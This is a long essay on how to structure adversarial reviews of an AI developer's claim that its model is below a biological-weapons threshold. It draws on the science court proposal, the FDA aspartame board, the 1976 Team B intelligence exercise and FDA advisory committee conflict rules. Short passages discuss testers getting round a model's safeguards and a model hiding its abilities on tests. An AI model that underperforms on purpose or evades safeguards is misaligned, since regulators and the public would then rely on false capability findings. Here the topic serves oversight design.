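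Becker and Marino first sent Mazur three claims: that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields of power lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show that these effects are harmless. Their opponents objected that the claims were vague and impossible to refute. To disprove the claim that fields "can" have effects, someone would have to rule out every possible effect. Mazur compares this to a claim that apple juice is harmful, since its defenders could only say that they had found no harm so far. He also cites a critic of supersonic aircraft who proposed the claim that exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which even a tiny reduction would make true.

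The revised list was much better. It stated that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. It gave measures for each category, such as height, blood pressure or reaction time, so a comparison of exposed and unexposed groups could now show the claim to be wrong. One of the four opponents still thought the claim almost impossible to judge, two found it specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino believed that one opponent had called biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not hold that view.

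The opponents then refused to go on to a hearing. One feared it would lend Marino's arguments a credibility they did not deserve, and another feared that an untried court might "go wrong". Mazur found that whenever he or Kantrowitz tried something like a science court, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded. These attempts included university hearings on chemical leaks at Love Canal and on missile defence. An AI developer that already has permission to release its model is on the winning side and has little reason to volunteer, so a regulator will probably have to make the review compulsory.

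Mazur also concluded that the court did not need judges. Once the parties had cleared up their misunderstandings, the few claims still in dispute could never be settled with the existing data. He would keep the referee and turn the procedure into a form of mediation. This conclusion may not apply to AI, because a developer can often rerun a model with more attempts or better tools within days, while a study of people living near power lines takes years. Judges would therefore be useful if they could order new tests.

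### Why no science court met

The full procedure came closest to being used in western Minnesota, where two electric utilities planned a 172-mile power line. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways, because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas, so the utilities proposed to run it diagonally across farmers' fields. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court on the line's effects on health and safety. Officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

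The utilities accepted the governor's choice of subject, but the farmers did not. They wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, compulsory purchase, and the effect on farming. They also wanted the governor to judge instead of the scientists. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed farmers involved in the protest and concluded that health had never been their main grievance. They objected to losing land without their consent for a public need they doubted. Health had become prominent partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, gave people a place to raise it. State hearings on the health claims did not end the conflict. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that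 the state rejected the claims and allowed construction. Opponents blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and someone shot and injured a guard.

The Minnesota case is good evidence for Casper's view that a great deal depends on which question is chosen, because a correct answer about electromagnetic fields would not have addressed the farmers' main complaint. Kantrowitz drew a different lesson, that the governor lacked the power to make anyone take part. He contrasted Minnesota with a review that federal energy officials held in spring 1977 to compare eleven alternative designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored it on physics, technology and appeal as a reactor.

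James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased with the review, although some critics did not take the job seriously. Other critics accepted a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. The officials could order this review, and they chose the procedure because ordinary peer review would have taken too long. The participants also shared a broad aim, unlike the farmers and the utilities.

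The proposal lost its sponsor at the national level when Jimmy Carter replaced Ford in January 1977. Carter had endorsed the general idea, but his science advisers had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said that people in Washington voiced support for new procedures but would not help create an institution they might not be able to control.

### The aspartame board

In 1980 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a Public Board of Inquiry on the sweetener aspartame, which is probably the nearest thing to a real science court. Two parties had objected after the agency approved aspartame in 1974. One was led by the consumer lawyer James Turner, and the other was John Olney, a psychiatry professor who had studied how certain amino acids affect animals' brains. Both parties gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that three qualified scientists from outside the agency heard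 the case. According to FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), the agency had never used this procedure before.

The board could not start immediately because an inspection had raised doubts about the records of the manufacturer, G. D. Searle. The FDA and a group of university pathologists spent more than two years checking 15 important studies and concluded that they were authentic. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) notes that the board itself did not examine how Searle had conducted its studies. Experts could not usefully argue about what the data meant until someone had established that the data were genuine.

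Olney, Searle and the FDA's food bureau all nominated judges. The acting commissioner chose a brain scientist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. The FDA asked them whether aspartame could contribute to brain damage and whether it might cause brain tumours in rats. It also asked them whether the agency should allow aspartame, given their answers, and if so with what labels. Kantrowitz would not have put that last question to the judges, because it was about policy.

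The original objections concerned brain damage. Olney raised the possibility of tumours while the agency was still framing the issues, and the commissioner added it although the food bureau disagreed. After three days of testimony, the board found for Searle on brain damage and for Olney on tumours. It withdrew approval until further animal tests could resolve the doubt about tumours. If the food bureau had written the questions alone, the board might never have considered that risk.

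A new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board in July 1981 and approved aspartame. The law required Searle to establish a "reasonable certainty" that the sweetener was not harmful. The board thought the rat studies had not ruled out tumours, but Hayes found that the evidence met the standard. He also cited a Japanese study that the FDA said supported his conclusion. Three of his five advisers on the tumour question were unconvinced by Searle's studies. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome" in a memo that UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) reported. The congressional auditors found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes, and the FDA later stood by his decision.

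Competent people therefore applied one legal standard to largely the same studies and reached opposite conclusions, much as Cranor would expect. The law specified who had to prove safety, but not how much doubt was reasonable. Because the FDA had asked the board for a ruling on approval, Hayes had to overrule three scientists outright. If the board had reported only how strong the evidence was and how far it could exclude a risk, he would still have had to justify accepting the remaining doubt, but the public could have seen more easily whether he disagreed with the board about the science or about how much risk to accept.

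### Later redesigns

Martin suggested in 1979 that a full science court was too elaborate for all but a few national questions. He preferred that existing agencies adopt its methods, especially cross-examination, a neutral referee and clear labels for uncertainty. In 2010, Jurs instead proposed a permanent federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction, in which judges with scientific expertise would hear the most complex technical cases. It would decide lawsuits rather than advise a government. It would have legal standards of proof, but would be less suitable for deciding whether to release an AI model because lawsuits often come after the harm.

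Sevier (2014), in *Redesigning the Science Court*, blames the failure of earlier proposals on their neglect of legitimacy, by which he means people's sense that they have had a voice in the proceedings. He designed a court that combines adversarial procedure, in which the parties control the evidence, with inquisitorial procedure, in which the decision-maker leads the search for it. In psychological experiments, people judging as litigants preferred this court to other ways of handling scientific evidence and thought it more accurate and more legitimate. The experiments measured people's beliefs about the court, so they cannot show that its verdicts would be more accurate. Still, the Minnesota farmers' refusal shows how much a science court depends on the parties accepting it.

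In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes replacing the scientist judges with a jury of citizens. Rival experts would argue before the jury, which would decide a question of policy and so would not have to treat the facts as value-free. This answers Casper's objection better than any other redesign. Its main weakness is that citizens may weigh technical evidence poorly, since the human judges tested by Carro and colleagues still made many mistakes after a debate. For AI, hazardous evidence would be a further obstacle. A citizen jury would probably be more useful if it chose which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, while scientists judged the disputed facts.

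### Three questions in place of "is this model dangerous?"

Suppose a developer finds that its model is below the capability threshold for biological weapons, and a challenger disagrees. If they are asked whether the model is dangerous, the developer will say that it gives attackers no meaningful help, and the challenger will say that it could help one. These answers have the same faults as Becker and Marino's first list. "Meaningful" has no agreed definition, and nobody can prove that a model could never help anyone. A referee could instead get the two sides to agree on questions like these.

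| Question for the judges | Where to look for judges | Value choice that remains |
|---|---|---|
| With its refusals removed and four attempts per task, what share of 100 agreed laboratory problems does the model solve? | Microbiologists outside biosecurity, specialists in educational testing | Which harms are serious enough to put on the test |
| Do people without biology training complete a harmless stand-in task more often with the model than with an internet search alone? | Statisticians who work on clinical trials | Which mistake is worse, restricting a safe model or releasing a dangerous one |
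| How many of ten skilled testers can get round the released model's safeguards within 100 hours? | Security engineers from banking or telecommunications | How capable an attacker the public should expect protection from |

To answer the first question, the judges can check the logs or order another run. But choosing the test problems requires a judgment about which harms matter. If the regulator is concerned only with attacks that could kill thousands, the test will leave out abilities that might help someone kill ten people.

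The second question shows how a value choice can enter after the test is over. Suppose 15 of the 40 people who used the model succeed (37.5 per cent), compared with 8 of the 40 who did not use it (20 per cent). On a standard two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time, so judges who apply the usual 5 per cent rule will report no demonstrated effect. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 37, so the trial has not ruled out that the model doubles a beginner's chance of success. The developer can accurately quote the first result and the challenger the second. The regulator has to say in advance which result would trigger stronger safeguards.

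The third question depends on an assumption about the attacker. A limit of 100 hours may be generous for a lone amateur, but a well-funded group could spend far longer. The judges can report how many testers succeeded and how long each took. They have no special authority on which attackers the safeguards should stop.

Even with all three answers, the regulator must decide whether the combination is acceptable. It should put the value choices in writing before anyone runs the tests, and let each side add a question it thinks the other has left out, as Olney did with the tumours.

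## Choosing the opposing team: Team B, 1976

A review also needs people to argue against the finding, and the choice of those people can determine the result, just as the wording of the question can. The best-documented case is the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outsiders reinterpreted the American government's own intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces. Two teams made useful contributions on technical questions. A third, which became famous, examined Soviet objectives, and nearly all of its forecasts that could later be checked were too alarming.

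### Six years of underestimates

Every year the American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet forces that could strike the United States. Officials in or close to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) led the drafting, and an agency that disagreed could add a dissent, usually in a footnote. The estimates affected arms negotiations and tens of billions of dollars in military spending.

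US intelligence estimates exaggerated the Soviet intercontinental missile force during the "missile gap" scare of 1957–1961, then badly underestimated it from 1963 to 1968. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
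| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The drafters assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would then stop building. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and had decided on more than 1,000 missiles. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an internal CIA review, adds that analysts had theories about why Soviet construction would end but no data on what might limit it. Dissent inside the government was not enough to correct the error. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, in 1964 expected the Soviets to have only 600 to 900 missiles by 1970. So it was reasonable to ask people outside the agencies to look at the same evidence.

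Such a request also deserved suspicion because politicians had already tried to slant the estimates. In 1969, while seeking support for a missile defence system, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the Soviet SS-9 missile carried, or soon would carry, several warheads that could hit separate targets, according to Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*. The drafters of the estimates disagreed. According to Garthoff, an aide to Laird also objected to a passage in which they doubted that the Soviets could ever attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and the CIA's director removed it. The State Department put the passage back as a dissent. Within a year or so, every agency accepted that the drafters had been right about the SS-9.

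### The board's request

In August 1975 Admiral George Anderson, chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, proposed a competing analysis to President Gerald Ford. The board's members came from outside the intelligence agencies and included the physicist Edward Teller. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted and, with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, suggested that the board first examine the estimate the agencies were already preparing. The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

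The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. Pulcini thinks Ford gave in because he was facing a challenge from hard-liners in his own party. Some board members were also helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed arms talks and détente, the easing of relations with Moscow.

Senator Gary Hart, in separate views attached to the Senate report, called the exercise a camouflaged political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He argued that the board thought the estimates deficient because it disagreed with their conclusions. That may be true of some members, but the errors of the 1960s were real whatever the board's motives. Those motives matter more for the review itself, because the board then took an active part in choosing the outsiders who would judge whether its complaint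 was justified.

### Two technical teams and one on objectives

The technical teams worked on the accuracy of Soviet missiles and on Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The three teams met on 9 September 1976 to discuss their work, and the minutes are in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Roland Herbst explained that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, because accuracy depends on the quality of the guidance system. There were no data on the guidance of the new SS-18 and SS-19 missiles, but his group believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed.

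Charles Lerch and Jim Drake spoke on air defence. Drake thought the Soviets could probably reduce an attacking bomber force to 10 or 15 per cent of its original size. Both men said they had too much data to evaluate in the time available. The questions these teams faced were hard but had numerical answers, such as how close a missile lands to its target or what share of bombers gets through.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team on Soviet objectives. The team was asked to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates indicated, but not whether the estimates were too alarming. If it found such a case, it was also to explain why the estimates had gone wrong.

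Team B's members were unlikely to raise that possibility themselves. The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose people known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Daniel Graham, a retired general, had pressed for changes to the estimates when he headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helped write them. Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the advisory panel, was a well-known critic of the arms talks. Several experts briefed the team, including George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief, who was already the most outspoken dissenter from the official view.

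The CIA minutes show that the team agreed on one of its main conclusions at its first meeting, on 18 August, before its members began to study the evidence together. Pipes noted that the board had given the team no fixed mandate and said that this was perhaps just as well. The members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including the assumption that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The team's library of documents would not be complete until the following Monday, but Graham and others already knew the estimates well, so the members had not necessarily ignored the evidence.

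### What the Senate committee found

The official analysts and the outsiders wrote their drafts mostly apart and then met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the technical exchanges the most rewarding, with give and take, and said the technical teams "clearly made a constructive contribution". Discussions with Pipes's team were more heated and settled less, although that team also made some useful technical criticisms. The committee concluded that Pipes's team represented only one segment of expert opinion and that its composition had predetermined the outcome.

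The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. A young analyst may know the evidence on a particular bomber better than a retired general and still lose an argument about Soviet strategy in front of senior officials. The organisers also supervised Pipes's team loosely. The board and Bush had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort criticising estimates from earlier years.

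The exercise was also wrong to treat the agencies as doves. They held a wide range of views, and Hart points out in the Senate report that the Defense Department had more people working on the official estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

Someone then leaked the results. On 26 December 1976 the *New York Times* reported that the challenge had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees, which the committee says was incorrect. Earlier that month, according to the CIA minutes, Pipes had told his team that officials had refused to declassify its report, and had discussed other ways to publish its ideas. Paul Wolfowitz, another adviser to the team, worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit it. The committee never established who leaked the results. The public got a garbled and one-sided account because nobody had agreed in advance on what people would be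 told.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Senate committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, but later evidence makes it possible to judge many of the specific claims. The later figures in the table are Garthoff's.

| Subject | Pipes's team in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would continue apace | The Soviet Union deployed none |
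| Military spending | Civilian needs were unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Total spending grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew at all |
| Civil defence | The Soviets could probably meet their goal, which the team put at under 10 million casualties | CIA studies by 1980 put casualties at about 40 million even with full sheltering and evacuation |

The team also overestimated the range of the Backfire and the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19, and expected a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. He was a former State Department official who had long taken a less alarmed view of Soviet intentions, so his general verdict is not neutral, but the counts of bombers and missiles do not depend on his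 opinions.

Missile accuracy is a less clear-cut case. Official estimates understated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s and overstated it from 1977 to 1980, and the error became clear only in 1983. Garthoff attributes the later overestimates to Soviet missile tests that went better than expected, not to the outsiders' arguments. The question was narrow and the exchange was constructive, but official analysts still got the answer wrong because they lacked good evidence.

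Team B's worst reasoning concerned submarines. American missile submarines were hard to attack because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean, and according to the official estimate, it was unlikely to learn how to within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without listening for them. It found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. No such threat emerged. If both finding a system and failing to find one were evidence of danger, nothing the analysts observed could have supported the official view.

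The team did present secret deployment only as a possibility, and it called for a thorough review by scientists with no stake in the answer. It was also right to question a confident ten-year forecast about research that American analysts did not fully understand, but it should have gone no further.

Team B's central claim, that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, is much harder to check. Garthoff says that no evidence has appeared that they ever believed they had, or could get, the necessary superiority. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) adds that even if the Soviets could in theory have destroyed American missiles, the outcome of an attack was so uncertain that this ability probably would not have brought them political gains.

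### The case for the team

Two senators defended the team in the same Senate report. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the exercise was meant to discover why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with the estimators. If the government had held such an exercise in 1962, he wrote, it should have chosen analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Bureaucratic committees seek consensus and become comfortable with their own arguments, so anyone who challenges them will seem biased to them.

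Malcolm Wallop objected to the committee's decision to judge only the procedure, not the substance. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can compare two estimates without asking which is closer to the truth. In his account, the estimators first predicted that the Soviets would not try to match the American missile force, then that they would not exceed it by much, and then that they would not seek decisive superiority. He thought this record warranted a critique that pushed hard in the other direction. He also denied that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data. Wallop wanted more competition of this kind, with separate teams each making the best case the evidence allowed.

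Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, traces the estimators' mistakes to "mirror-imaging", the habit of attributing American ideas to Soviet leaders. American scientists, he argues, had persuaded the government that the only rational use of nuclear weapons was to deter others from using them. The scientists assumed that the Soviets must think the same way, because they treated strategy as a scientific problem with one correct answer. Soviet officers, however, were writing in their own journals about how to win a nuclear war. The agencies relied on satellites and electronic surveillance, which can count missile silos but cannot show what a government intends to do with them.

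The best support for this argument comes from the CIA's internal review. The reviewers went through the estimates since 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. They found that the Soviets had considered a doctrine of assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, and that Soviet material available at the time would have helped analysts see this. They also found that only about half the comparisons of American and Soviet strength in several recent estimates had reasonable support. But they rejected several of the team's examples and complained that the team had asserted its alternative view of Soviet aims without documenting it.

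Pipes is less convincing on what the Soviet build-up meant. He contrasts it with American restraint after the 1960s. Garthoff replies that the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers in 1963–1967, slightly more than the 1,050 the Soviet Union added in the following five years. The United States then switched to putting several warheads on each missile, and in 1980 it had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Military writings about victory are also weak evidence of what political leaders expect, since officers in any country plan to win the wars they may have to fight.

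People still disagree about how much the exercise changed. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sympathetic to the team, credits the team's report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The institute's published excerpts leave out the sentence about choosing members for their somber views. Garthoff thinks the exercise had little direct effect, although it encouraged like-minded military officers and made some CIA judgements more equivocal. A useful change of format came soon afterwards. According to a cover note in the State Department's collection of historical documents, a January 1977 estimate of Soviet objectives set out two lines of argument side by side, to help readers understand the dispute rather than to resolve it.

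### Should challengers all disagree in the same way?

Moynihan was right that a team meant to test a consensus needs people who doubt it. The experiments on sincere dissent also suggest this. But when everyone on a team already holds the same view, readers learn very little from its verdict.

Suppose a panel distrusts an AI developer so much that it would object to 95 out of 100 wrong capability findings and 90 out of 100 correct ones. If a judge initially thinks a finding is equally likely to be right or wrong, the panel's objection should raise the judge's estimate of the chance that it is wrong only from 50 per cent to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent. A more varied panel might object to 80 out of 100 wrong findings and 20 out of 100 correct ones. Its objection should raise the estimate to 80 per cent.

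A one-sided panel may still produce an excellent argument, as Pipes's team did about mirror-imaging. The judge should examine that argument on its merits and give almost no weight to the fact that the panel objected. In 1976, officials and newspapers could easily give weight to the objection without examining the argument, because the conclusion was simple and the supporting evidence was secret.

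A team that leans one way will also miss errors in the other direction. The estimators had been too optimistic in the 1960s, but Garthoff reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. In 1976 the State Department's intelligence bureau took a calmer view, arguing that the Soviets were trying not to fall behind in the quality of their weapons, but nobody organised a team to develop that case. Garthoff says the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

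Wallop's argument is also partly right. A fair procedure is worth little if it does not make answers more accurate, and the Senate committee could not show that the technical exchanges had done so. But Pipes's team did badly on Wallop's own test of accuracy. One set of results is also weak evidence about a procedure, because a team can be right or wrong by luck. Officials have to decide whether to trust a review long before they know who was right. They need procedural rules when the review begins, and a record of precise forecasts from both sides that can be scored later. The forecast of 500 bombers was wrong, but it was precise enough to score.

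### Composing a team for an AI review

In the earlier example, a developer finds that its model is below the threshold for biological weapons. A regulator that wants a team to challenge this finding should give the team narrow technical questions, like those a science court's referee would draw up. Such questions are closer to the ones the technical teams answered in 1976 than to the question of Soviet intentions that Pipes's team argued about. They are also easier to answer than those technical teams' questions, because the challengers can run the model, whereas Herbst could not inspect a Soviet guidance system.

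Narrow questions can leave broad assumptions unexamined. The missile forecasts of the 1960s failed because of a broad assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted, which a team restricted to missile accuracy would not have found. The challengers should therefore begin by listing the assumptions behind the developer's finding, and the regulator should turn as many of them as possible into tests. For example, if the developer assumes that attackers will not retrain the model, the team can measure how much retraining improves the model's score.

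The team's members should disagree with the finding for different reasons, and some should not disagree with it at all. One might suspect that the developer did too little to elicit the model's abilities, which would make the score too low. Another might suspect that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, which would make it too high. A specialist in educational testing with no public position on AI risk could check both claims. Neither the developer nor a campaign group that has already called the model dangerous should choose the team, though both could nominate members, as the parties did for the aspartame board. Team B recommended that future adversary teams have different members each time, which would also make it harder for challengers to build a career on one conclusion.

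Either side could have the more senior people. A famous professor might overwhelm the young engineer who ran the developer's tests, or a company's chief scientist might overwhelm a small nonprofit's researchers. The regulator should choose people of similar standing for each side and include those who know the data best. It can also require both sides to submit their main arguments in writing, where confidence and reputation count for less.

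The two sides should finish this written exchange before the developer publishes the finding or releases the model. The challengers would first write down which test results would persuade them that the model is below the threshold. This guards against the submarine mistake. If the model scores badly, a challenger may suspect, sometimes reasonably, that it is hiding its ability, but the challenger must then propose a test that could show that the suspicion is false.

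The challengers would next submit a risk case in numbered points, and the developer would answer each one. A neutral referee would keep both sides to the agreed questions and record when either side strayed from them. A referee would have made it harder for Pipes's team to drift into criticising old estimates. The two sides would also agree on a public summary of their remaining disagreements, with hazardous details removed, and the regulator would publish it alongside the finding. Each side would then have less to gain from leaking its own version.

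## Screening reviewers for conflicts of interest: FDA advisory committees

Team B's organisers chose its members for their opinions. American rules on expert advisers mostly screen for financial interests, which are easier to measure. The FDA's advisory committees offer the best evidence on how well this works, because they vote in public on specific products. Researchers have compared thousands of these votes with the members' declared ties to drug companies.

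### How a committee reviews a drug

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or medical devices, and it usually decides whether to send a product to one. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the system. Standing members serve for up to four years. The agency generally asks the public for nominations, but the commissioner or the health secretary can also appoint people without them, and staff can add temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. Most voting members are doctors and scientists. Consumers and patients usually have one representative each, and an industry representative may attend but cannot vote.

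Before the meeting, the company seeking approval (the sponsor) and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing paper, and the agency publishes both. The sponsor then presents its trials to the committee, the reviewers present their analysis, and members question both. Members of the public can also speak. The committee discusses the agency's questions and usually votes on at least one. Members vote simultaneously, so nobody can wait to see which side is winning. They then explain their votes. The FDA considers the advice but makes its own decision.

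This procedure is partly adversarial. FDA reviewers receive individual patients' results, so they can rerun the sponsor's analysis and dispute it publicly before the committee. Few challengers in other fields have such good access to evidence. But nobody assigns the reviewers to oppose the drug, and they often support it. The two sides do not cross-examine each other, as Arthur Kantrowitz wanted in a science court. The agency also chooses the judges, writes the questions and makes the decision, whereas the parties to the 1980 aspartame inquiry could nominate judges.

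The public hearing is a weak check on the sponsor. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, counted 771 public speakers at drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. Of these, 284 declared a specific financial tie, usually to the sponsor, and sponsors had flown speakers in on 47 occasions. Patients who describe how a drug helped them may be sincere, but sponsors are unlikely to fly in patients whom the drug harmed.

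### From disclosure form to waiver

Each member first fills in a confidential form listing investments, jobs, grants, consulting work and other interests linked to the topic of the meeting, including those of a spouse or dependent child. FDA staff compare the form with the agenda. They rely on what members declare because officials regard other sources as unreliable or not directly relevant.

Committee members are generally temporary federal employees, so a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars them from taking part in matters that could affect their own financial interests or those of close family. If a member has such an interest, the FDA must either exclude the member (recusal) or grant a waiver that lets the member take part. The law allows waivers mainly when the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work, or when the committee's need for the member outweighs the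 potential conflict.

In January 2025, a member of an FDA advisory committee reviewing an injection for leg pain owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and the stock made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments, excluding property. The agency must publish such a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, including the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver.

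Some ties, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, fall outside the statute but could still make a reasonable person doubt a member's impartiality. The FDA can then issue an "appearance authorization" allowing the member to take part. It issued 123 of these in fiscal years 2018 to 2024 and published none, because officials believe that federal ethics regulations generally forbid publishing them.

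The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 limited waivers for financial conflicts of interest. The permitted rate of waivers fell in yearly steps, to 75 per cent of its 2007 level by 2012. Committee vacancies reached 24 per cent in fiscal year 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, and Congress removed the limit that year. Waivers still did not become common again, and they covered no more than about 4 per cent of participants in any fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. The American Medical Association has urged the FDA to keep public trust without losing its best experts.

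Outsiders cannot easily tell how the FDA now screens members for conflicts. Until 2019 its website carried a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether to waive it. The agency withdrew the document to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. Without one, the public can read a waiver but cannot check whether the agency would have given the same waiver to someone else. GAO recommended that the FDA set a deadline for the new guidance and publish the method it is using until then, and the Department of Health and Human Services agreed.

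### Ties that the rules miss

The form covers mainly current interests, and it covers speaking, writing and expert-witness work only for the past year, so it misses payments a company makes to a member after the vote. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that 40 of 107 physicians who had voted on drugs later received more than $10,000 each in earnings or research support from the drugs' makers or their competitors. This does not prove that anyone bought a vote, since companies want to work with leading specialists anyway. But a member who expects such work has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, and the form does not record that expectation.

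Money can also reach members indirectly. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies that year. At 11 per cent of the meetings, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The disclosure form covers such ties in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. Some representatives may therefore have left these ties out without meaning to hide them.

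Intellectual commitments are even harder to screen for. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter from a National Academies study of the FDA's committees, distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", which means being already convinced of an answer. FDA regulations let the agency remove a member whose demonstrated bias prevents them from giving objective advice, but there is no form for measuring that bias. As with the judges of a science court, excluding everyone who has an opinion would deprive the committee of expertise. Financial screening does not catch intellectual commitments, so it would probably have done little to change Team B.

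### Whether financial ties change votes

Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of 16 drug committees. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting participant declared a conflict, but only 1 per cent of members' appearances led to recusal. When the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members at the 76 meetings with a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, no result changed from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse.

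The recount reduced the margin in the drug's favour at 31 of 43 meetings and increased it at 8. Much of this change may be due to arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts of interest, removing them cuts the margin from 12 votes to 9, although everyone agreed. The study included unanimous votes in this count, so the comparison of individual members at divided meetings is more informative.

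*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Its size made it possible to distinguish members with financial ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

| Study | Member's tie | Association with voting for the drug | Statistically significant |
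|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 | No |
| Lurie and colleagues | Competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues | Any affected company | Relative risk 1.10 | Yes |
| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 | Yes |
| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | No |
| Pham-Kanter | Advisory board of the sponsor only | Odds ratio 4.97 | Yes |

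The two measures are not directly comparable. A relative risk of 1.10 means that if 60 per cent of members without ties vote for a drug, 66 per cent of members with ties do. An odds ratio multiplies the odds instead. The odds for members without ties are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and multiplying them by 1.49 gives about 2.2, or 69 per cent in favour. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the same calculation gives 88 per cent.

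The studies seem to disagree about ties to the sponsor, but Lurie and colleagues had only 11 usable meetings with such ties, so Pham-Kanter's result deserves more weight. A member who works for several rival companies has less reason to please any one of them, which would explain why exclusive ties matter more. The estimates of 1.49 and 1.16 are not far apart, though, and the lack of a statistically significant result for members with several ties does not show that they are unbiased. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) reports that members who received speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than members without ties to vote for the sponsor.

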